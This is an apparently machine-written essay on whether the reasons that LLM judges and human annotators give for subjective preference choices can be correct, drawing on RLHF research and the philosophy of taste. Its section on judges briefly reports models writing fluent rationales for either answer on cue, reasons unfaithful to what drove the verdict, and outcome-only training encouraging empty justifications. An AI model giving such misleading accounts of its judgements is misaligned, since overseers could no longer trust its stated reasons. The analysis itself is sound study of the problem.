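# Whether rationales for subjective preference judgements can be correct

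## Preference labels, judges and the reasons they give

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to continue text. That training alone does not make a model give the answers people prefer, so developers show people pairs of answers, record which one each person picks, and train the model to give answers like the ones picked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Having people compare answers is slow and expensive, so developers now give part of the work to other language models, which compare the two answers, write out reasons and then pick one. When the answers differ only in style, it is not obvious what could make those reasons right or wrong.

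### How labels come about

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt an annotator, or a majority of annotators, chose. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how two datasets collected these labels. For MultiPref, 189 people recruited online compared about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four people on each pair. Each person marked the better response or called a tie, and rated any preference as slight or significant. For HelpSteer2, roughly 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States scored responses individually for helpfulness from 1 to 5, with three to five workers on each of about 12,000 pairs. The preference is the difference between the two scores, which Zhang and colleagues treat as slight if it is one point and significant if it is two or more.

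Much of this detail never reaches training. Projects usually reduce the annotators' marks to a majority vote, so a three-to-one split and a unanimous choice are recorded identically. HelpSteer2's original public release also left out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. A majority-vote label also includes no reason for the choice. Some projects ask annotators to explain their choices in writing, partly because this seems to make people compare more carefully, but most reward models need only the choice.

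One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One response has 356 words and goes through a numbered list of factors to consider, starting with style. The other has 53 words and begins by saying the choice depends on "the individual's personal preference". The annotators disagreed over which was better, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to verbosity, meaning how much detail a reader wants. Annotators disagree, with at least one having more than a slight preference, on over 30% of the pairs across the two datasets.

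*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair of answers to a question about the height of a rectangular prism with a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base area of 16 square decimetres. Both answers divide 96 by 16, but one gets 6 and the other gets 5. This comparison is checkable because a fact settles which response is better. The necklace pair is subjective because its ranking depends on the reader's taste or aims, so no answer key settles it.

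### From labels to scores

A reward model turns labels into numbers. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The most common way to fit the scores to the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which fits on one line:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about 73%, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelled choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

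Suppose a model is trained on a single pair, where three of four annotators chose A. If all four labels go into training, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, which gives A a 75% chance of being preferred. If only the majority's label goes in, the fit keeps improving as the gap widens, without limit. The effect is less stark in a real reward model, which scores thousands of pairs with the same parameters. In either case, the output for the necklace pair is two numbers, which don't show whether length or content decided the choice.

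### Judges that write before they choose

A generative judge is a language model that writes a rationale, the text it gives as its reasons, and then a verdict, its choice between two responses. It is also called a generative reward model when developers use its verdicts as training reward. Ye and colleagues instruct their judge to choose the answer that does best on "coherence, accuracy, coverage, and overall quality", then give it the question and the two answers. It returns a short explanation and the number 1 or 2. In the prism example, the explanation is that Answer 1 gives a complete solution and Answer 2 contains a calculation error.

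To train the judge, the researchers sampled several judgements from an ordinary chat model, sorted them by whether the verdict matched the preference label, and trained the model to favour the matching ones. Nobody had to write or grade a rationale. Compared with a score-only reward model trained on the same data, the judge agreed with the labels more often on creative writing tasks (72.4% against 69.4%) and about equally often on mathematics (85.0% against 84.8%).

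Sometimes all the sampled judgements favoured the same answer, so Ye and colleagues also told the model which answer was better, once truthfully and once falsely, and asked it for the rationale. By changing the hint, they could obtain a judgement in favour of either answer to any question. A fluent rationale is therefore weak evidence that a judge's verdict is right.

One reason a rationale should be correct, even when the verdict is right, is that people read it and it may influence them. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), paid annotators rated how plausible an answer to a question was, on a five-point scale from impossible to very likely. Some saw a language model's argument for the answer, some saw one against it and some saw both, and their ratings were compared with those of people who had seen no argument. The arguments swayed the ratings of people and of other models. The study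 used ratings of single answers, though, so the effect on a person checking a judge's choice between two responses could be larger or smaller.

The rationale may also steer the verdict. Because the judge writes the rationale first, the probability of a verdict is a sum over all the rationales the judge might have written, each counted by how likely it was:

P(verdict | pair) = Σ P(verdict | rationale, pair) × P(rationale | pair)

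Ye and colleagues' results on how much rationales contribute are mixed. On their ordinary data, a judge trained to give only a verdict did about as well as one that also wrote rationales. They then altered the mathematics training data so that the preferred answer was always lengthened by repeating its own points. The judge that wrote rationales learned less of this bias towards length. When the better test answer was no longer than the worse one, the judge that wrote rationales picked it 59% of the time and the verdict-only judge 47%. When the better answer was longer, the figures were 68% and 83% respectively.

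Finally, training can reward the rationale itself. Outcome-only training rewards a judge only for matching the preference label. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that two judges who match the labels equally often therefore get the same expected reward, however different their reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that after outcome-only training, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from about 18% to 62%. Empty claims, such as one response being "more detailed", also became more common. Another language model classified the reasons, so the exact percentages depend on its reading. Their remedy is to multiply the reward for the verdict by a score for the rationale, which they compute by comparing it with reasons that people wrote. Anyone who rewards rationales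 in this way first has to decide what a right one looks like, because training will push the judge towards it.

### Grounded, faithful, plausible, correct

Four words for a good rationale need keeping apart.

A rationale is *grounded* when its statements about the two responses are true of their text. Sun and colleagues test something close to this by breaking the rationale into single claims and using a language model to score how well the cited evidence supports each one. They score a conclusion no higher than its weakest premise.

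A rationale is *faithful* when it names what actually produced the verdict. An unfaithful rationale can go unnoticed. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which language models relied on a hidden cue to reach an answer but did not mention it in their written reasoning.

A rationale is *plausible* when a reader finds it convincing. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that plausibility shows that a model can write a readable account of a decision, but not whether the account reflects what led to the decision. The paper is about models that explain human choices, but the distinction also applies to models that explain their own.

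The necklace pair shows how far these can come apart. The cases below are invented.

- **Grounded only.** A judge picks the long response because it happened to come first, a known weakness of such judges. Its rationale is that the long response has an even number of words. This is true, since 356 is even. It would persuade nobody, and it had no part in the verdict.
- **Faithful only.** A judge that favours brevity mixes up the two responses and picks the long one, on the grounds that it is much the shorter. Brevity really did drive the verdict. The statement is false of the text, and anyone who glances at the pair will see that.
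- **Plausible only.** A judge picks the short response, again because of its position. Its rationale is that the short response commits to an answer and does not hedge about personal taste. Someone who wants a quick answer, and who does not go back to the text, may well accept this. But the short response opens with exactly that hedge.

A rationale can also have all three properties. Suppose one judge picks the short response because of its length and explains that 53 words are enough for a question about a gift. Another judge picks the long response because of its detail and explains that a buyer needs several factors to weigh. Both rationales are grounded, faithful and likely to convince many readers, but they support opposite verdicts.

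A rationale is *correct* when the reasons it gives really are reasons why the chosen response is better. Ye and colleagues use a similar working definition, under which a rationale should show an accurate understanding of the question and answers, offer a reasonable and correct analysis, and contain no factual errors. They score separately whether the rationale and the verdict agree.

A judge can pick the right answer and still give an incorrect rationale. In one example, soldiers have five days to build a 2,000-metre line. They build 350 metres on each of the first three days, and the question is how much they must build on each of the last two. The judge correctly picked 475 metres, but its rationale also described the rival answer, 700 metres, as accurate, which arithmetic alone shows is wrong.

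*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One response sympathises and offers advice in a bulleted list, while the other lectures on the physiology of anxiety. The judge picks the sympathetic response because its list is easy to scan. Lai and colleagues count this as a right verdict for a wrong reason, since the intended criterion was empathy. Most readers will agree, but calling the reason wrong depends on a view about what a person in that situation needs. The response does contain a bulleted list, so the rationale's statement about it is true, and no calculation shows that empathy was the reason that counted.

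### Two positions on what can be supervised

Lai and colleagues hold that "for high-quality preference data, the underlying logic is sufficiently objective" to train on. They grant that several valid lines of reasoning may lead to the same choice, and that strict matching against one of them could penalise the others. They think this problem is mostly theoretical, because the strongest models' rationales seldom depart from the reference rationales, which are treated as correct. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the language model Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference rationales, drawing on human reviews for only one of the three datasets, and judged whether the other models' rationales matched them. Some of the agreement may only show that strong models reason alike.

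Much also depends on what "high-quality" means. When Wang, Liu and colleagues built a test set for creative writing, three annotators labelled each of 350 examples, and the researchers kept only the 207 on which all three agreed. The reasons in that set may well be fairly objective, but this is partly due to the selection, which would have excluded a pair like the necklaces.

The opposing position is that a rationale can be correct only if the comparison it explains can be checked. On this view, a rationale for the necklace pair can be grounded or faithful, but not correct. The argument draws on a finding by Zhang and colleagues that over 75% of the disagreements they examined involved matters such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt, which they attribute more to individual taste than to annotators' mistakes. If taste decides the ranking, a reason that holds for one reader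 may not hold for another.

Some researchers already work as if this were so, without arguing for it. Ye and colleagues trained their judge on poems, headlines and mathematics problems, but graded its rationales only on the mathematics data, which they called "relatively more objective". Their human graders agreed closely on whether those rationales were correct, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Sun and colleagues give no rationale supervision on pairs where they can identify no verifiable issue that matters to the comparison. Both groups decline to grade rationales outside those limits, but neither claims that such rationales cannot be correct.

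## What a rationale asserts and what could make it true

Suppose an annotator prefers the short response in the necklace pair and writes: "The second response is better. The first runs to 356 words, which is far too long for a question about a gift, and that is why it loses. Anyone would agree." This rationale is hard to judge correct or incorrect as a whole because it contains four claims, and something different would make each one true.

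### Four claims in one rationale

When the annotator says that one of the responses has 356 words, she states a fact about that response. Anyone can check this by counting the words in the text, and the answer does not depend on who is counting.

She also relies on the standard that length counts against an answer to this kind of question. Measuring an answer's length cannot settle whether that standard is true. Her own taste or the purpose of the question might make it true, or perhaps nothing could.

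"That is why it loses" is an explanation, and it can be false even if the response is long and the annotator dislikes length. A dull opening, for example, might have put her off before length mattered. One test is to imagine the same response cut to a reasonable length. If she would then have picked it, length is why it lost.

"Anyone would agree" could be a prediction that other people will agree or a demand that they ought to. The prediction is false, since the annotators of this pair disagreed. A survey can't refute the demand, but the demand is justified only if something gives her standard authority over people who do not share it. Many rationales don't include a reason to think it has that authority.

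Ordinary wording tends to combine a factual claim with a standard, as "too long" and "verbose" both do. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out in *Of the Standard of Taste* that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing and blames affectation and coldness, but that this agreement vanishes "when critics come to particulars". He thought the praise or blame was part of what the words meant. Nobody will deny that verbosity is a fault, because calling a text verbose already criticises it, but people can dispute whether 356 words about necklaces is verbose. A rationale that consists mostly of such words is hard to disagree with but conveys very little.

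### An additive model of taste

The simplest way to write down a person's standards is to give each feature of a response a weight. Annotator i then values response y at

V(i,y) = Σ w(i,k) × f(k,y), summed over the features k

Here f(k,y) is how much of feature k response y has, and w(i,k) is how much that feature matters to annotator i. The weight is negative if the feature counts against a response. The annotator prefers whichever response has the higher total.

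For the necklace pair, assume that only the length of a response and the number of factors it offers the buyer matter. The long response has 303 more words than the short one. Its list is numbered up to six, so assume that it covers six factors and the short response covers one. Using invented weights, suppose that two annotators, Ana and Ben, both give 0.2 points for each factor, but Ana takes off 0.5 points per hundred words and Ben takes off 0.1.

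| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of 303 extra words | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Effect of five extra factors | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Lead of the long response | −0.5 | +0.7 |

Ana prefers the short response and Ben prefers the long one, though they agree about every fact. They also agree that length counts against a response and that including more factors counts in its favour, but they differ in how much length counts against it. A rationale stating only that length counts against a response would therefore be true of both of them and would not explain why they disagree.

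Both can also give a true explanation. Ana can say that the long response lost because of its length, since without the penalty for length it would have won by a full point. Ben can say that it won because it covers more factors, since he would have preferred the short response by 0.3 if the number of factors did not matter to him.

A rationale can be wrong even when the choice is a matter of taste. If Ben wrote that he chose the long response because he likes long answers, he would be wrong about his own taste, since his weight on length is negative. Whether he ought to like long answers is irrelevant. Whether people know their own weights well enough to avoid such errors is a separate question, as is whether anyone else could estimate the weights from their choices.

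The explanation can be less clear-cut even in this simple model. Suppose Ana also dislikes numbered lists, and the list lowers the long response's score by another 1.2 points. The response now loses by about 1.7. It would still lose by 0.2 if she ignored its length and by 0.5 if she ignored the list, so ignoring either feature alone would not change the result, although length has the largest effect. "It lost because of its length" is then true if it means that length hurt the response most, but false if it means that the response would have won if she had ignored its length. Few rationales are precise enough to show which one the author meant.

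### Picking without a reason

A third annotator, Carla, gives 0.2 points for each factor and takes off 0.33 points per hundred words. The long response loses 1.0 points for its extra words and gains 1.0 for its extra factors, so she is indifferent. If the form doesn't let her mark a tie, she has to take one of the responses anyway, as a shopper takes one of several identical tins from a shelf. Philosophers call this picking, as opposed to choosing.

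Carla has reasons in favour of each response, but no reason to pick one over the other. If she picks the short response and writes that it won because it was brief, her explanation is false. The response is brief and she does dislike length, but that did not decide her choice. She would be correct to write that the two were tied and that she just picked one.

Something probably made her choose the short response, perhaps that it was nearer her cursor. A rationale that mentioned the cursor would then be faithful, because it would give the cause of her choice, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to think the short response better.

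Exact ties like Carla's should be rare, but people may end up just picking a response more often than that suggests. In the model, Carla should prefer the long response by 0.07 points if it is cut by 20 words. A real person who could not decide before might still be undecided, perhaps because she doesn't notice such a small difference or because she can't weigh a short answer against a thorough one on a single scale. In either case, a confident rationale will overstate how far her reasons decided the choice.

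Reward models tend to predict a preference where annotators see a tie. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref and tested them on new pairs. Where most annotators had marked a tie, the ideal output would be a 50% chance of each response being preferred. A model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average chance of 66% on these pairs, and 79% on pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice. Training on every annotator's label separately lowered these averages to 58% and 67%. Skywork-Reward, a larger model released by another team, averaged 76% on the ties.

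A generative judge that has to choose response 1 or 2 also has to give reasons for its choice. When most people consider the pair a tie, those reasons may accurately describe the responses and still explain a preference that hardly anyone has.

### Qualified critics

The additive model takes each person's weights as given. Nothing in the model makes Ana's weights better than Ben's, so it gives no basis for claiming that others should agree. Hume tried to find a basis for that claim.

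Hume began with the view that tastes cannot be wrong. A feeling "has a reference to nothing beyond itself", so a thousand people may feel differently about a poem without any of them being mistaken. But he thought that people treat all tastes as equal only when the things they are comparing are close in quality. Someone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, alongside Milton would be as ridiculous as someone who claimed that a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

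Hume argued that some qualities in objects are naturally suited to please people, but that many people fail to notice them. He illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

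For Hume, a good critic has strong sense, delicate taste, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. The standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of such critics. On this view, a rationale is correct if it points to qualities that these critics would find in the responses and gives those qualities roughly the importance that the critics would.

For Hume, freedom from prejudice includes judging a speech from the position of its intended audience, and this applies directly to annotators. One of the MultiPref prompts that divided annotators comes from someone who has overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and is not sure what it means. One response mentions the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, while the other speaks more generally of the absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. Zhang and colleagues use the pair to illustrate disagreements over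 complexity, which arise when responses suit people with different backgrounds and goals. An annotator with a physics degree may well prefer the more technical answer. But the question came from a beginner, so a rationale that praises the technical answer for precision only a physicist would appreciate seems mistaken in Hume's sense.

Hume himself asked where these critics are and how anyone can tell them from pretenders. A common version of this worry is that the theory is circular, because people identify good critics by the good works they admire and good works by the admiration of good critics. Hume answered that whether a person has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact. People may argue over it for a long time, but it isn't a matter of taste. This answer is more convincing for some of the qualities than for others. Practice is easy to check. So is the ability to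 notice small differences, for instance by planting a minor flaw in a response and seeing whether the annotator finds it. Good sense is harder to test without looking at which judgements a person makes.

For the necklace pair, though, the theory's main limitation is one Hume built into it. He thought temperament and the customs of an age or country would cause some differences even among good critics. A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One man prefers "conciseness and energy" and another prefers "a copious, rich, and harmonious expression". Such preferences are innocent and pointless to argue about, because no standard could decide between them. This describes Ana and Ben almost exactly. Ana may be right about the fact, the standard (as a standard of her own) and the explanation, but she is wrong to add that anyone would have to agree.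 Hume called it an error for a critic to approve of only one style of writing.

### Reasons as directions for looking

Ana's weight on length is a general rule that applies to every response she reads. The philosopher Arnold Isenberg, in "Critical Communication" (1949), denied that critics rely on such rules. Cross, in *Art Criticism as Practical Reasoning*, quotes the theory Isenberg was attacking. It divides criticism into a verdict ("this poem is good"), a reason (the poem has a certain quality) and a norm (any work with that quality is good to that extent). The reason supports the verdict only if the norm is true, and such norms do not seem true. Cross gives the example of flatness, which might be a merit in a painting by Mondrian and a defect in a sculpture by Judd.

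Isenberg proposed instead that a critic's reasons are "directions for perceiving". When one critic wrote of a wavelike contour in El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz*, he wanted people to look along the line of figures and see what he had seen. He did not mean that wavy outlines improve paintings.

Many rationales for creative writing are more like this than like Ana's. One MultiPref prompt asks for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. One response has a "mumbling pot where the sizzle-hiss plays", and the other is set in a "kitchen-bramble, where the skillets sing". An annotator might say that "sizzle-hiss" sounds like what it describes, but she would probably not accept the rule that every such word improves a poem. On Isenberg's view, her rationale is correct if a reader who rereads the poem with it in mind hears what she heard. *Aesthetic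 Communication* (2025) separates the question of whether remarks like hers get across what the speaker noticed from whether they justify a judgement, which was Isenberg's main concern.

This may not count as giving reasons. Cross points out that one might also get people to see a painting in a particular way by hitting them on the head or giving them special glasses, and neither is an argument. Robert Hopkins has defended Isenberg by arguing that some perceptions support others. Someone who sees how delicate a Botticelli figure is may then come to see that it is prissy, so a critic who points out the delicacy provides something like a premise. Cross is not sure that this is enough. He suggests instead that critics give reasons to do something, namely to look at a work or engage with it in a certain way. On his account, the annotator's remark about "sizzle-hiss" is correct if that feature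 makes it worthwhile to read the line aloud and listen to it. *Must Reasons be Either Theoretical or Practical?* objects to the assumption behind the whole debate that a critic's reason has to be a reason either to believe something or to do something.

Both accounts make sense of how people talk about poems, but they fit preference labels poorly, because those labels require a ranking. A rationale for the "kitchen-bramble" poem might point out that "bramble" suits a nonsense poem, and a reader might hear that too. That rationale and the one for the other poem would then both be correct, although they support opposite choices, and neither would show which poem is better.

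Other philosophers have tried to save general rules by weakening them. *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) describes two attempts. Stephen Davies limits the rules to types of work, such as romantic symphonies or Hollywood Westerns. John Bender turns them into tendencies, so that works with a certain property tend to be better for having it. The entry objects that a narrower rule may still have exceptions, and that critics who have seen a work do not call it "likely to be good". A critic could also learn such a rule only by first judging which works are good without it.

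The last point also applies to preference labels, since any general weights must come from particular choices. But limited rules seem more plausible for chatbot answers than for art. Isenberg claimed that nobody would say in advance, of any purely descriptive statement about a work, "If it is true, I shall like that work so much the better". Yet someone reading on a phone may well say in advance that she will like an answer better if it is under a hundred words. So Isenberg's argument gives us good reason to doubt general rules about the bean poems, but weaker reason to doubt Ana's rule about gift advice.

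### Words that no list of features settles

Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that people can apply words like "graceful", "balanced" and "tightly-knit" only by using taste. He contrasted them with features that anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can pick out, such as pale colours or a large number of characters. Rationales are full of words of the first type, such as "warm", "engaging" and "flows well".

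Sibley argued that no set of ordinary features is enough to guarantee that such a word applies. He contrasted "delicate" with "intelligent". There is no fixed list of what makes a person intelligent, but being good at chess can only count in favour, and with enough evidence of this kind nobody could reasonably deny that the person is intelligent. However, someone could learn that a vase is pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled and still wonder whether it is delicate, because it might turn out to be insipid. Sibley did accept that features can rule a word out. For example, a painting entirely in pale pastels can't be garish.

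He also noticed that the same feature can improve one work and harm another. Regular metre can make one poem powerful and another monotonous, and a colour that makes one picture delicate may spoil another.

The additive model cannot represent this, because it gives each feature the same weight whatever else the response contains. Suppose a reader likes being given six factors to consider, but only in a list, and likes lists, but only if there is enough to put in them. Each feature is worth nothing to her without the other, but together they are worth one point. In an additive model, two features that add nothing separately must also add nothing together.

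The usual fix is to add a term that multiplies the two features together and has its own weight. This works, but the number of terms grows quickly. Twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Sibley was more pessimistic. He thought an aesthetic quality could depend on one exact combination of details, so that a slight change "might make all the difference". Combinations also complicate explanations. If the reader above picks the response with the six-item list, removing either the list or the extra factors would have lowered its score by the full point. "It won because of the list" and "it won because it covered more" are equally true, and neither is the whole explanation.

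The weights may also depend on what kind of text the reader takes the response to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Kendall Walton, who imagined a society that makes "guernicas", works with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but with surfaces that stick out from the wall like relief maps. Picasso's picture is violent and dynamic when seen as a painting, but it might be cold or dull when seen as an unusually flat guernica. Walton thought that it really is violent, because Picasso intended it as a painting and painting was an established category in his society. Similarly, the long necklace response might seem bloated as a chat reply and brisk as a buying guide. But the user asked only whether gold or silver is better for a gift, which doesn't show which kind of text they wanted, so there may be no correct category for the response.

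For Sibley, then, a correct rationale uses a word that applies to the response and points to the details that make it apply in this case. The details don't have to support a rule. He described seven things critics do to help other people see a quality. They point out ordinary features, name the quality, connect the two, use metaphors, make comparisons, repeat themselves and gesture. The writer of a rationale can do all of these except gesture.

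Someone may follow all of this and still not see the quality. Sibley admitted that the critic will eventually give up and conclude that the other person, or perhaps the critic himself, lacks sensitivity. Nothing, it seems, could then show who is right. Sibley answered that every kind of concept has its own methods. To show that a book is red, one takes it into good light, and to show that a figure has fourteen sides, one counts them. Being unable to prove by argument that something is graceful is no stranger than being unable to prove a checkmate in ten moves with an art critic's gestures. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a proof, but it helps less when two careful readers have both looked and still disagree. The comparison with colour relies on people mostly agreeing once the light is good, and annotators often don't reach that kind of agreement.

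Sibley imagined a man with no sensitivity who tries to hide this by studying which objects other people call delicate and working out rules from them. The man will often be right, but he is guessing. A small change in an object could mislead him, and someone could easily convince him, with a false explanation, that the wrong object was delicate. A judge trained only to match labels might be in the same position, and its verdicts on familiar kinds of response would not reveal it.

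Sibley said he was discussing the ability to notice things, and he set aside questions about what people like. Ana and Ben could both notice that the long response is thorough and differ only in whether they want a thorough answer. In a later paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Sibley added that some qualities are positive in themselves. It makes sense to say that a work is good because it is comical, even though comedy can harm a particular work, but "it is good because it lasts twelve minutes" doesn't make sense without more explanation. Similarly, "It has only 53 words" becomes a reason to prefer the short response only when Ana adds something, such as that the user asked a simple question.

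### Disagreement without fault

If good critics can differ without either being at fault, Ana and Ben might both be right. In *Faultless disagreement*, Max Kölbel (2003) describes cases where one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, Felicity believes that Picasso is better, and both know the work of both artists well. Kölbel thinks most people would intuitively accept that such cases exist. In a disagreement over the amount of money in a bank account, by contrast, rightness is what Dugas calls "zero-sum", so at most one person can be right.

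There is a short argument that faultless disagreement is impossible. *Alternatives to Relativism* sets it out step by step, using the principle that anyone who denies something true is at fault. Applied to the necklace pair, it goes as follows:

1. Ana believes that the short response is better and Ben believes that it is not.
2. Suppose that neither of them is at fault.
3. Suppose also that the short response is better. Then Ben has denied something true, so he is at fault, which contradicts step 2. The short response is therefore not better.
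4. But then Ana believes something untrue, so she is at fault, which also contradicts step 2.
5. So at least one of them must be at fault.

Kölbel avoids the problem by giving up the assumption that the claim is simply true or false. "The short response is better" could be true from Ana's perspective and false from Ben's, with no fact about which perspective is right. Ana would then be at fault only if she believed something untrue from her own perspective, for example if she called the long response better despite her weights. On this view, a rationale is correct if it is true from its author's perspective, so Ana and Ben can both write correct rationales for opposite choices.

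This solution may leave no real disagreement. When two people disagree about a bank balance, each has some reason to check again. According to *Disagreement Relativism and Doxastic Revision* (2014), a faultless disagreement never gives either person a reason to change their mind, which makes it doubtful that they disagree at all. The additive model has the same problem. If Ana learns Ben's weights, she learns something about Ben but gets no reason to adjust her own.

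There are ways to resist the argument without making truth relative. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that actual faultless disagreements about taste are compatible with an ordinary realist account of what taste claims mean. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, defends a view that Crispin Wright once held, on which two people with the same information and standards can disagree without either having reasoned badly, even though only one of them is right. If "at fault" means having reasoned badly, this view contradicts the principle behind the proof. A rationale could then be incorrect through bad luck, and its author would not be to blame. However, Ana and Ben have different standards, so the view does not straightforwardly cover them. Anyone who says that one of them is wrong would have to explain what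 makes one set of weights the right one.

It is also possible that Ana and Ben don't disagree. If "the short response is better" just means "I prefer the short response", Ana's statement and Ben's are both true. The instructions annotators receive affect whether a rationale can be wrong about the response or only about the annotator who wrote it. MultiPref's annotators had to say which response they preferred, so two opposite labels can both be true. HelpSteer2's annotators rated how helpful each response was overall. If one gives a response 2 out of 5 and another gives it 4, they do seem to be making incompatible claims about the response, though annotators may not read their instructions so literally.

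### Whether others should agree

Ana's demand for agreement has a long history in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, Immanuel Kant thought that a judgement of taste had to be both subjective, resting on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure, and universal, so that the person making it expects everyone to agree. He separated such judgements from judgements that something is merely agreeable, which are equally immediate but make no claim on anyone else. He did not think that judgements of taste followed from rules, and wrote that he would stop his ears if someone cited famous critics to prove that a poem was beautiful. A preference for short answers about necklaces probably belongs with the merely agreeable, so Ana should drop the demand. An annotator who admires one of the bean poems has a better case for demanding agreement.

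Such a demand for agreement may not be something that can be true or false. Largely following Kant, Collins argues in *A Norm of Aesthetic Assertion and Its Semantic (In)Significance* that aesthetic statements are special because of a norm about when people may make them, not because of their meaning. If so, an annotator who demands agreement without being entitled to it has broken a norm but may not have said anything false. A grader could then mark the claim as unjustified, but it would be odd to check it against the responses as one checks a word count.

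Philosophers also disagree about whether people normally make this demand. In *Convergence, Community, and Force in Aesthetic Discourse*, Riggle argues that people don't discuss taste in order to get everyone to agree, and that aesthetic claims are usually invitations. He thinks people should support each other's individuality in these conversations. On this view, Ana's rationale amounts to something like "try reading these as someone who wants a quick answer". Ben could accept the invitation, see the appeal of the short response and still prefer the long one, and this would not show that Ana was wrong.

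In *The Hope of Agreement*, Hansen and Adams defend the opposite view, which they take from the philosopher Stanley Cavell. On this view, a person who makes an aesthetic judgement must feel something about the object and be ready to argue for the judgement when others disagree, to try to persuade them. Ana's rationale would then be inadequate if she had no reply to Ben's objection that a buyer needs several factors to weigh.

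Someone who can defend her choice at length has probably thought about it. A model judge's defence is weaker evidence of thought, because the model that Ye and colleagues used would defend either answer if they gave it the right hint.

A demand can also arise in practice without anyone stating it. If a developer trains a chatbot on Ana's labels, Ben will get short answers too. Ana only had to say what she preferred, but the developer needs a reason for applying her weights to Ben.

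## The annotator's own reasons as the standard

One way to avoid applying Ana's weights to Ben is to define the correct rationale for a preference label as whatever reason the annotator who made it would give. If Ana says that the long necklace response lost because of its length, that is the right rationale for her label, and Ben's label has a different one. Nobody has to find qualified critics or get people to agree.

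Ana's word is strong evidence of what her own standard is, but it can't settle how long the response is or whether others ought to agree with her. Her remaining claim is that the response lost because of its length. Judging rationales by the annotator's own reasons works only if annotators usually know what made them choose.

### How HelpSteer annotators write their reasons

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes what Nvidia's researchers believe was the first public dataset of general chatbot comparisons with reasons written by people. Annotators scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marked neither as valid. The form had no option for a tie, because the researchers wanted annotators to commit to a choice and look harder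 at small differences. Annotators also justified their choice in a free-text box, usually in about four sentences.

The researchers don't say whether annotators wrote the justification before or after choosing, but the texts read as if the choice came first. Annotators state which response is better only in the first sentence in 57.6% of the texts, in both the first and last sentences in 27.5%, and only at the end in 7.3%. This is weak evidence, since someone can think a comparison through and still put the conclusion first.

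In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave annotators stricter instructions for a larger dataset. They listed the ranking before the explanation and asked for 10 to 50 words, which had to open by stating which response was better and by how much. They told annotators to avoid vague statements, lists and first-person statements such as "I think that...".

The rule against the first person matters for the proposal because it stops Ana from writing "I prefer short answers to simple questions", which is the claim she is best placed to make. She would have to write something like "Response 1 is too long", which sounds like a fact about the response. The researchers also told annotators which criteria to put first. Length was supposed to affect the ranking directly only if the responses tied on everything more important, and annotators were then told to slightly prefer the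 shorter one. If an annotator writes that the shorter response is slightly better, we can't tell from the text whether she is expressing her taste or following instructions.

The instructions seem to affect what people write. Wang, Zeng and colleagues asked annotators comparing computer code to check whether it had enough explanatory comments. Those annotators used words about length or detail in 38.0% of their justifications, compared with 31.3% for general prompts, and the researchers think the instruction probably caused the difference.

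A language model classified 5.9% of the HelpSteer2-Preference justifications as discussing stylistic qualities such as being friendly, funny or persuasive, and 1.4% as discussing whether a response matched the user's own views or writing style. Earlier research had found that such things substantially influence people's judgements. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance. That may be right, but the figures would also be low if a friendly tone had swayed annotators who did not realise it or did not mention it.

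The researchers then filtered out some of the reasons. For each pair, they kept only the three preferences closest to each other, and they dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. This removed 10% of the pairs. They also left out of training the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues filtered their data similarly, partly because wide disagreement suggests that a pair is "overly subjective". So the reasons used in training are less likely to concern the pairs for which the proposal would be most useful.

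For one version of the data, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues randomly picked one justification for each pair from the annotators whose preference matched the overall one. This excluded the reasons of annotators who disagreed with the overall preference, although on this proposal those reasons are as correct as anyone else's. The researchers also left out the 7.6% of justifications that did not state a preference, because they needed a uniform format. Some of these said the two responses were equally good, which the form gave annotators no way to record. Carla, who was indifferent between the necklace responses, could have written such a justification.

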